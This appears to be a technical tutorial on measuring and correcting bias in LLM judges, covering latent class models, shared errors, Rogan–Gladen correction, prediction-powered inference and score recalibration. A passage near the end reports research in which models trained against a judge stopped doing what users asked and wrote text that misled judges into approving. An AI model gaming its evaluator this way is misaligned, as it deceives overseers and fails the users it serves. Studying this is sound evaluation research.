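Three judges who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains: the prevalence (the true share of positive items), three sensitivities and three specificities. If the judges' errors are independent, the share of items that all three mark positive is

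(p × s₁ × s₂ × s₃) + ((1 − p) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃))

where p is the prevalence, s is a judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The other patterns have similar equations, which gives seven equations for seven unknowns.

The method works because judges with independent errors agree more often than chance only when they respond to the same truth. The covariance between the verdicts of judges 1 and 2, which measures this extra agreement, is

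p × (1 − p) × (s₁ + c₁ − 1) × (s₂ + c₂ − 1)

Comparing the covariances of the three pairs of judges shows how well each judge separates positive items from negative ones. The pattern across all three judges then determines p.

Each judge must also be better than chance, which *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) expresses as s + c > 1. Otherwise the equations have a second solution with positive and negative swapped. For example, good judges rating items with a prevalence of 30% would give the same verdicts as equally bad judges rating items with a prevalence of 70%. Two judges are enough only if they rate two sets of items with different prevalences, according to the counting rule in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*.

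The assumption that errors are independent is easier to defend for laboratory tests than for language models. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* assumes independence because its three typhoid tests have different biological targets. But two of the tests detect antibodies, so both could miss a patient who hasn't produced any yet. LLM judges all read the same text, and many have learned from similar data.

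Chen and colleagues report verdicts that show what can go wrong. Three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, marked 1,000 texts as toxic or not. Experts had determined the correct labels, which the table compares with the solution of the seven equations.

| | Estimated from the verdicts | Measured against expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that are toxic | 51% | 65% |
| GPT-4: sensitivity, specificity | 97%, 87% | 80%, 87% |
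| GPT-4 Turbo: sensitivity, specificity | 87%, 92% | 66%, 85% |
| Claude 2: sensitivity, specificity | 43%, 89% | 35%, 86% |

The estimates even get the direction of GPT-4's lean wrong. GPT-4 flagged 56% of the texts as toxic, which is about 5 points above the estimated share of 51% but 9 points below the true share of 65%. This error can't be detected from the verdicts alone, because the wrong solution reproduces all eight frequencies exactly.

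Shared misses explain much of the error. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic texts, whereas they would have shared only about 4.5% if their errors were independent. The equations count most of these texts as harmless, which lowers the estimated prevalence of toxic text and makes every model look better at catching it.

A fourth judge would give 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns. The six extra frequencies could reveal some shared errors, but Chen and colleagues' proof implies that no number of judges can rule out all shared errors.

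### How often do judges make the same mistakes?

Shared errors are common, and choosing stronger judges from different developers doesn't prevent them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. The three stronger models made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

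The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

By this formula, the three strong judges are equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each pair hardly changed the correlation, and the experiment doesn't identify what causes it.

Shared errors can also lean in one direction. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and about half of these errors were false reports of a contradiction. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent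 judges. The Dawid–Skene latent class method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on these pairs (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another dataset.

Judges of different designs can share errors too. The LLM judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors on the graded items, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent apart from a common tendency to score too low. Some of these "errors" may be faults in the reference, though, because human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 that had several human ratings.

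The evidence is weaker for a bias that models share with each other but not with people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had models describe their own behaviour, then had people and LLM judges rate samples of it. For responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's. Contreras calls this suggestive because it is one result from 25 models. The judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated more strongly with word count than people's did (0.87 against 0.44). But the human ratings were so noisy that their correlation with word count could hardly have exceeded 0.56, so noise may explain much of the difference.

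### Consistency without accuracy

A judge's verdicts can be internally consistent and still be wrong. Zhu measured the consistency of verdicts on the science answers with KR-20, a common statistic that is high when answers that satisfy one point on the checklist tend to satisfy the others. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the lenient judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it did not reveal the leniency.

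At realistic error rates, KR-20 depends far more on which answers are judged than on how accurate the judge is. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. When the answers also varied more in quality, doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% left KR-20 almost unchanged (0.451 and 0.457).

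Errors that follow a pattern can even raise KR-20. It would have averaged 0.470 if the real judge had made the same number of errors independently. The judge's errors instead clustered within particular questions and answers, which made its verdicts look more consistent. Scores that bunch together are a better warning sign, but they don't show which way a judge leans either.

### Re-scoring the same items after an update

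One kind of change is easy to find without human ratings. The user keeps a fixed set of items with the judge's original scores and has the updated judge score them again. For each item,

new score − old score = new signed error − old signed error

because the reference score is the same both times and cancels out. If the average on 50 essays falls from 3.6 to 3.2, the judge has become 0.4 points harsher on those essays. It may have been right before and be too harsh now, or it may have been too lenient before and be right now.

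A small set can be enough. In Sunkavalli's audit, 20 essays revealed most of the version changes. But scores also change when the model doesn't. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 items. It therefore helps to score the set several times before any update, to learn how much the average normally moves. Repeating the test on a schedule also makes sense, because a provider can update a model without changing its name.

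As in a comparison with human raters, the set should cover the whole scale. It should also resemble the work the judge currently marks. If a school sets a new kind of essay, the judge's offset may change even though its scores for the old essays don't.

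## How can an average or a pass rate be corrected with a few human ratings?

If people rate a small random sample of the items a judge has scored, their ratings show how far off the judge's average is. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then uses those estimates to correct the judge's pass rate. Prediction-powered inference uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error, and works for any numerical score. Both methods correct the average but leave individual scores unchanged.

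With about 100 human ratings, either method can remove most of the bias. But the corrected figure still has a wide margin of error, and with many current judges it is hardly more precise than the average of the human ratings alone.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. Let t be the true pass rate, p the share of answers that the judge passes, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so

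p = q₁t + (1 − q₀)(1 − t)

Jain and colleagues' regression for programming feedback fits this same equation to many judges at once. For a single judge with known error rates, solving it for t gives

t = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose that 60% of the answers are good, and that a lenient judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. It passes 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73 of the answers, which is 13 points too many. The correction gives

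(0.73 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.33 ÷ 0.55 = 0.60

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. Because the formula divides by J, a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. If the researcher overestimates the specificity of the judge described above as 65% instead of 60%, the corrected pass rate is 63% instead of 60%. For a judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, J is only 0.1, and the same 5-point overestimate gives a corrected pass rate of 73% instead of 60%. When J is 0, the judge passes the same share of answers whatever the true pass rate is, so no formula can recover the true rate.

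The correction can also produce an impossible pass rate. If the lenient judge passed only 35% of another set of answers, the corrected rate would be −9%. Lee and colleagues cut such values off at 0% or 100%, but a result far outside that range suggests that the error rates don't apply to those answers.

### The margin of error

The uncertainty comes from both samples, the large set that only the judge has scored and the calibration set that people have rated too. For a judge that has scored n answers, and a calibration set with m₀ bad and m₁ good answers, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected pass rate as

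[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Suppose the lenient judge has scored 1,000 answers, and people have rated 100 others and found 40 bad and 60 good. The three terms in the square brackets are about 0.00020, 0.00096 and 0.00029. Dividing their sum by 0.55² gives 0.0048, so the standard error is 6.9 points and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 13.5 points. If the judge scored a million answers instead, only the first term would shrink, and the margin would still be 12.6 points.

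If the researcher used only the 100 human ratings, the margin would be 9.6 points. The correction removes a 13-point bias, but in this case the researcher would do better without the judge.

The formula also fails when a judge makes no mistakes on a small sample. If the judge is right about all 30 good answers, its estimated sensitivity is 100% and the estimated variance is zero, although a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would get all 30 right about one time in five. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count when calculating their interval, which turns 30 out of 30 into 31 out of 32.

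### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the average of the human ratings and adjusts it using the judge:

corrected average = human average on the calibration set + (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the calibration set)

Suppose people pass 58% of the calibration set, and the judge passes 72% of the calibration set and 73% of the large set. The corrected pass rate is 0.58 + (0.73 − 0.72) = 0.59. The estimate is one point above the human pass rate because the large set appears slightly better than the sample people rated. This equals 0.73 − (0.72 − 0.58), which is the judge's pass rate on the large set minus its measured offset of 14 points.

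This works even if the judge is inaccurate. If the calibration set is a random sample, the judge's averages on the two sets differ only by chance, so over many samples the difference in brackets averages out to zero, however lenient or harsh the judge is. The name dates from 2023, but survey statisticians have long used an equivalent formula, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch*.

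A poor judge can still make the estimate noisier than the human average, because chance differences between its two averages then say little about the true scores. An extension called PPI++ multiplies the difference in brackets by a weight:

weight = covariance of human and judge scores ÷ ((1 + m ÷ n) × variance of the judge's scores)

Here m is the number of items in the calibration set and n is the number in the large set. When n is much larger than m, the weight is the slope of the line that best predicts the human score from the judge's. A weight of 0 leaves the judge's scores out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI.

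The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same form, with a weight of 1 ÷ J. The table applies all four weights to the lenient judge, with 100 human ratings and 1,000 answers that only the judge has scored.

| Method | Weight | Corrected pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0 | 58.0% | ±9.6 points |
| PPI++ | 0.61 | 58.6% | ±7.8 points |
| PPI | 1 | 59.0% | ±8.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.82 | 59.8% | ±13.5 points |

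All four methods are right on average, but they differ in precision. PPI++ chooses the weight that gives the smallest margin of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for yes/no verdicts and large samples, no other standard method is more precise than PPI++, and that ordinary PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

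### Graded scores

PPI works with numeric scores as well as yes-or-no ones. If people give 50 essays an average of 3.4 out of 5, and the judge gives an average of 3.1 to the same essays and 3.2 to the full set of 2,000, the corrected average is 3.4 + (3.2 − 3.1) = 3.5.

PPI++ can also correct for range compression. Judge C's marks rise by only half a point for every point on the teacher's scale, so a difference of 0.1 between two of its averages represents a true difference of 0.2. The weight for Judge C would therefore be close to 2.

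Using a single weight amounts to fitting a straight line between the judge's scores and the human ones. In simulations by Chen, Lu and colleagues, the intervals stayed valid when the true relationship was curved, but they were wider than necessary. Fitting a curve, or averaging the human scores separately for each judge score, made them narrower.

Rogan–Gladen is harder to extend to scales with more than two scores. Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a full table of how often the judge gives each score to items at each true level. A five-point scale requires estimating 20 separate error rates from the same few human ratings.

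PPI must also be adapted when people rate smaller units than the final score describes. For example, Precision@K, a common measure of a search engine, is the share of the top K results for a query that are relevant. People label individual documents, but the score is calculated for each query, so *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reformulates PPI to estimate query-level scores from document labels.

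To correct a pass rate on a graded scale, a researcher can subtract the judge's offset from every score before applying the pass mark. *BenGER* tried this with five judges that re-scored the same legal solutions. At a fixed pass mark of 50 points, stricter judges passed fewer solutions. Subtracting each judge's offset from blind human graders largely restored the pass rates, but most of the systems had only 15 solutions each. Subtraction can't undo range compression, so it left too few people above the cut-off in Lin's depression study.

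### How well do the corrections work?

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using a test set of 1,000 answers and a calibration set of 200. They tried 21 true pass rates from 0% to 100%, with 10,000 repetitions. The usual 95% interval around the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except near the few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended, across all the pass rates tried.

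Results on real data are similar for bias but less encouraging for precision. Both teams used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes for 10% of the comparisons. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. The intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

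Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against each of three rivals, using two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. They had 414 to 494 human votes per rival and calibrated on a random 10% of them, repeating this 1,000 times. Their intervals for the win rate were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Method | How often the interval was right | Average width |
|---|---|---|
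| No correction | from 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| PPI++ | close to 90% | 27–30 points |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 35–44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 points |

Rogan–Gladen was useless here because an interval 76 points wide covers most of the possible win rates. PPI++ did much better, but mostly because of the human votes. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval about 25 points wide. The two judges, with estimated values of J between 0.14 and 0.46, were too inaccurate to add anything. Similarly, Lin found in the depression study that the 40 questionnaires alone did nearly as well as the corrected ratings.

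A better judge helps. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested several versions of PPI on the R-Judge benchmark, where the judge's average was about 13 points off. The corrections removed the bias, and their 90% confidence intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone. Narrowing the intervals that much without the judge would take about 40% to 55% more human labels.

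A judge that agrees closely with people can still need the correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons in which the true scores did not differ but the judge was biased. With uncorrected scores on a rating scale, false findings of a difference were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often describe as almost perfect agreement. This is probably because such a judge makes few random errors, so even a small bias can be statistically significant. For yes/no verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false finding about 37% of the time. With PPI, the rate stayed near the intended 5%.

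### When is the judge worth using?

The benefit of PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. If people rate m of N items, the corrected average is about as precise as

m ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − m ÷ N))

human ratings. For the lenient judge ρ² is 0.37, so its verdicts on 1,000 answers turn 100 human ratings into the equivalent of 150. With 50 human ratings out of 1,000 items, a ρ² of 0.2 is worth 12 extra ratings, a ρ² of 0.4 is worth 31, and a ρ² of 0.6 is worth 66. Arawjo recommends aiming for at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2, where the gain may be too small to repay the trouble.

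The number of human labels a judge can save is also limited, which matters most when testing new models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge is no more accurate at its task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction of its yes/no verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the formula above, this means ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. In their experiments on two benchmarks, the savings rarely exceeded half, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

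With very few human ratings, even PPI++ can do worse than ignoring the judge. In large samples it never does, because a useless judge gets a weight of zero. But a researcher has to estimate the weight from the same small calibration set, and the estimate is never exactly zero. For normally distributed scores, Mani and colleagues show that PPI++ beats the human average only if the correlation is above

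1 ÷ √(m − 2)

which is 0.24 for 20 human ratings and 0.14 for 50. A good judge can easily meet this condition, and the cost of failing it is small. With 20 ratings and a judge whose scores are pure noise, the variance rises by about 5%.

A more serious problem is that the standard PPI++ interval is always narrower than the one from human ratings alone, even when the estimate is less precise. In a test on protein-structure predictions with a correlation of 0.81, the PPI++ interval with 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the interval from the labels alone. Mani and colleagues found that splitting the labels restores proper coverage. The researcher uses one half to set the weight and the other to make the correction, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Splitting the labels raises the required correlation for 20 ratings to 0.35.

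The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a much more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues calculate when it gives a more precise estimate than human ratings alone, assuming that the judge can score an unlimited number of items. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%, because human ratings alone are already fairly precise when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges did. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

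### Which items should people rate?

For PPI, people should rate a random sample of the items, because the judge's offset on items chosen for looking interesting or difficult may differ from its offset on the rest. A researcher can still sample at random within known groups. In the R-Judge test, sampling separately from each area of application gave the narrowest intervals.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each system under test and treats 15 as the minimum. To compare systems on the same questions, people should rate every system's answer to each sampled question. The researcher should also finish adjusting the judge's prompt beforehand, using items outside the calibration set, because a prompt tuned on that set makes fewer mistakes there than elsewhere, which makes the correction too small.

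Rogan–Gladen leaves more freedom, because it needs only the two error rates. A researcher can choose how many good and bad answers to include, and it pays to include more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues show that for a fairly accurate judge the best split is roughly

m₀ = (1 ÷ p − 1) × √((1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)) × m₁

If their simulated judge, which has a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90%, reports a pass rate of 50%, a set of 200 human-rated answers should contain 127 bad answers and 73 good ones, or about 1.7 bad answers for every good one. With 1,000 judge-scored answers, this split makes the interval 6% or 7% shorter than an even split does. A pilot with about ten good and ten bad answers is enough to set the ratio.

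Answers already known to be good or bad are harder to find. Exam questions with an answer key can supply them, but otherwise people have to rate the answers first. Choosing which answers to rate by the judge's verdict does not work. If people rated only answers that the judge had failed, the judge would have caught every bad answer in the sample, and the judge's specificity would appear to be 100%.

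### Using error rates from another system

Measuring a judge's errors once, on one model's answers, and reusing the result for every new model would save a lot of work. Whether that is safe depends on what changes from one model to the next.

If only the true pass rate differs between the calibration and test sets, Rogan–Gladen still works but PPI does not. Suppose the lenient judge's calibration set comes from a weak model that gets 25% of its answers right, and the judge passes 53.75% of them. The judge then passes 73% of a new model's answers, of which 60% are right. PPI estimates 0.25 + (0.73 − 0.5375), or 44%. Rogan–Gladen divides the difference by 0.55 before adding it, and gives 60%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where Rogan–Gladen was the only one of five methods to remain unbiased when the two sets had different true pass rates. It can correct for the change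 because it gives the difference more weight, which is a drawback when the two sets are alike.

This only works if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A stronger model's mistakes may be subtler and harder to catch. Dorner and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which a judge marks yes/no questions against its own answers, and every model it marks is right wherever the judge is right. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, model A answers 85 and model B answers 95. A's answers differ from the judge's only on the 5 questions that A gets right and the judge gets wrong, so A scores 95. B's answers differ on 15, so B scores 85. The better model gets the lower score, and the judge's sensitivity is 94% for A but only 84% for B.

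Small differences in a judge's error rates between models can have large effects on the corrected pass rates. Suppose two models both get 60% of their answers right, but the lenient judge's specificity is 60% for the first and 50% for the second. The judge passes 73% of the first model's answers and 77% of the second's. If the researcher uses the judge's error rates on the first model to correct both, the corrected pass rates are 60% and 67%. The correction widens the false gap from 4 points to 7 because it divides the gap by 0.55.

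*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real models. The study used two judges to compare Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference under each judge, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

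| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, a calibration set for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, a calibration set for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

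The uncorrected judges got the direction of the difference wrong, and sharing a calibration set made the error about 2.2 times as large under Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large under Gemma 4 31B. Both intervals in that row are far below zero, so a researcher would have concluded with confidence that the worse model was better. Separate calibration sets required twice as many labels and removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful.

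PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size by 9 or 10 points. Both judges led to nearly the same overestimate, so the cause may be which questions were labeled rather than the judges.

The trouble in biology arose because the judges could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. J was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting any corrected comparison.

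A shared correction can be wrong even when the difference in J is small. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero under both judges. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind under one judge and 6 under the other, and both intervals excluded the true difference. PPI++ with separate calibration sets put Gemma about 1 point behind, with intervals that included the true difference. Checking J for each model also requires human labels for each model, which reduces the labelling that sharing saves.

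If the error rates depend on something measurable, such as the length of an answer, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long answers and correcting each group on its own. This requires enough human ratings in every group, and it can't correct for differences nobody has measured.

Researchers can also reuse a correction on new systems if they test it each time. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a curve that converts a judge's scores into reference scores for one system. For each new system, they collect a few more reference scores and test whether the average remaining error is zero. If it isn't, they must recalibrate or give up on estimating that system's average. On 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-5's scores as the reference, the correction worked for three variants of the original system but failed for a system designed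 to be unhelpful, whose corrected scores were still too high.

A few human labels can reveal only a large failure. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, it takes about 125 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 in their average. A system that passes a check with 30 labels could still be off by several percentage points.

### Models trained to please the judge

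Developers also use judges in training. A model writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is the hardest case for a correction based on earlier error rates, because training also makes the kinds of answer that the judge wrongly accepts more likely.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a controlled version of this process. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three other models to score well with those judges. Most of the models eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge used to train them.

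When the judge scored without reasoning first, the reference model's scores for the trained models rose for a while and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The judges' agreement with the reference model on ordinary answers did little to predict the fall. The largest judge that didn't reason first agreed with the reference model about as well as the best judge that did (0.88 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

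When the judge reasoned before judging and had learned from the reference model's own reasoning, the reference model's scores kept rising. But when the researchers read more than 100 examples from one of the trained models, they found that it consistently failed to do what the user had asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge into approving. This text also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a separate creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this small model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

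In such a case, correcting with old error rates can raise the pass rate even further above the truth. Suppose only 10% of a trained model's answers are good, but the lenient judge now passes 97% of all its answers. With the sensitivity and specificity measured before training, Rogan–Gladen gives (0.97 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.55, or 104%. This impossible result is a warning, but if the judge passed 90% of the answers, the corrected figure would be a plausible 91%, and the error could go unnoticed.

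A second LLM judge may not reveal the problem either, since the same trick worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The safest remedy is to have people rate a new random sample of the trained model's answers. PPI++ still works with such a sample, but if the judge's scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones, PPI++ will give them a weight close to zero and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the human ratings.

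## Can individual scores be repaired?

Individual scores can be repaired only in part. A rule fitted on a calibration set can convert the judge's scores to the human scale. This recalibration can remove an offset and widen a compressed range, but it can't correct the judge's ranking of the items. Changes to the prompt can alter the ranking, although their effect on the offset is hard to predict.

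Individual scores can be wrong even when their average is correct. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, gives the example of a rule that converts every score to the human average. The new average is right, but the best and worst essays get the same mark. A judge can also give the right number of each score from 1 to 5, but to the wrong essays. Morandi therefore recommends separately checking the average, the typical error on one item and the distribution of scores.

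### Five recalibration rules

| Rule | What happens to a score | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the offset | It moves by the same amount as every other score | The judge's average error is the same at every level |
| Linear map | It becomes a + b × score | The average error changes steadily along the scale |
| Equipercentile matching | It becomes the human score with the same percentile rank | The human and judge scores come from the same items, or from equally good ones |
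| Isotonic fit | It becomes the average human score for items with that judge score, smoothed so that it never falls as the judge's score rises | Items with higher judge scores are, on average, at least as good |
| Moved cut-off | It stays the same, but the decision changes at a different score | The share of positives is known |

Equipercentile matching comes from educational testing, where it converts marks between versions of an exam. If a judge gives a 5 to the top 10% of essays and a 4 to the next 20%, while teachers give a 5 to the top 30%, the method changes the judge's 4s to 5s.

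Suppose the essays that the judge scored 2, 3 and 4 have average human scores of 2.6, 2.4 and 3.9. The average drops from 2.6 to 2.4 as the judge's score rises from 2 to 3, so an isotonic fit pools those two groups. Every 2 and every 3 then becomes the same score, which is 2.5 if the groups are equally large.

All five rules also work only if the calibration set resembles the items the judge will score later and neither the judge nor the human raters change how they score.

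### A compressed judge, step by step

Judge C from the first section follows the rule

J = 3 + 0.5 × (T − 3)

where T is the teacher's mark and J is the judge's. On a set of essays with an average mark of 3, the offset is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. An essay worth 5 still gets a 4, and one worth 1 still gets a 2. Solving the equation for T gives the inverse map:

T = 3 + 2 × (J − 3)

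This turns the 4 back into a 5 and the 2 back into a 1.

A real judge also makes random errors, and the inverse map doubles them. If the judge gives an essay worth 5 a mark of 4.5 instead of 4, the map returns 6, which is off the scale. Capping scores at 5 removes these high errors but leaves the low ones, so the corrected scores for the best essays are again slightly too low on average.

Regression and equating give flatter lines. Regression predicts the teacher's mark from the judge's with the smallest average squared error. Linear equating, the straight-line version of equipercentile matching, gives the judge's marks the same mean and spread as the teacher's. Their slopes are

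regression: correlation × (teacher's standard deviation ÷ judge's standard deviation)

equating: teacher's standard deviation ÷ judge's standard deviation

The correlation is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so regression always gives the flatter line. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the teacher's marks and 0.5 for Judge C's random errors. Judge C's marks then have a standard deviation of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.71 with the teacher's.

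| Map | Slope | Standard deviation of corrected marks | Average mark for an essay worth 5 | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 0.71 | 4.0 | 0.71 |
| Equating | 1.41 | 1.00 | 4.4 | 0.77 |
| Inverse map | 2 | 1.41 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

In this example, regression leaves every mark unchanged. The judge compresses the scale, but an unusually high mark is also partly luck, and the two effects cancel out.

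Regression works best when each essay needs the most accurate single mark. However, it leaves too few marks at the extremes, so it estimates poorly how many people pass or need treatment. Equating is better for that purpose because it restores the spread of the human marks. The inverse map is useful for comparing the averages of large groups, such as a weak school and a strong one, because the noise it adds to individual marks mostly averages out.

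When a score is used only to decide whether an essay passes, moving the cut-off can be enough. A teacher's pass mark of 4 corresponds to 3.5 on Judge C's scale, so the cut-off for Judge C can be set at 3.5 without changing any scores.

Random error in the human scores affects the three maps differently. It makes a regression less precise but doesn't change its expected slope. Equating gives the corrected scores the same spread as the human ratings, including the part caused by error. If single human ratings have a reliability of 0.7, their spread is about 20% wider than that of the true scores. An inverse map estimated from the same ratings would have a slope of about 2.9 instead of 2, because regression to the mean makes the judge's scores look more compressed than they are.

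### How well do the rules work?

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 recalibration methods on four judges and five datasets, all with five-point scales. A version of equipercentile matching that updates after every new human score ranked first overall. It cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and brought the distribution of scores closer to the human one. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.49 before and after recalibration.

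A few hundred human scores were enough to bring each method close to its lowest error. With 200 scores, the error was typically 5% to 6% above that minimum, and with 100 it was about 9% above. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset in which every question has its own rubric. A single conversion rule can't correct a judge that scores too high under some rubrics and too low under others.

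Averaged over all the methods, recalibration also closed 84% of the difference in error between the small, cheap judge GPT-OSS-20b and the more expensive GPT-5. But the gap widened for the even smaller Qwen3.5-2B, possibly because up to 20% of its outputs were unusable.

The best rule depends on the size of the calibration set. Morandi compared a straight line with a small neural network, which can fit a curve. The test used a simulated judge that scored 0.71 points too high, with GPT-4's scores as the reference. With 100 reference scores, both methods nearly removed the offset and had similar errors on single items, but the straight line matched the distribution better. With 1,500, the network had an error of 0.32 points and the straight line 0.36. The simulation included a curve that no straight line can fit, so the network's advantage may be smaller with real judges. In Sunkavalli's essay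 audit, a straight line did little better than subtracting the offset.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic fits memorized the calibration set when the judges' combined scores took only a few distinct values. It recommends a simple two-parameter curve when labels are scarce.

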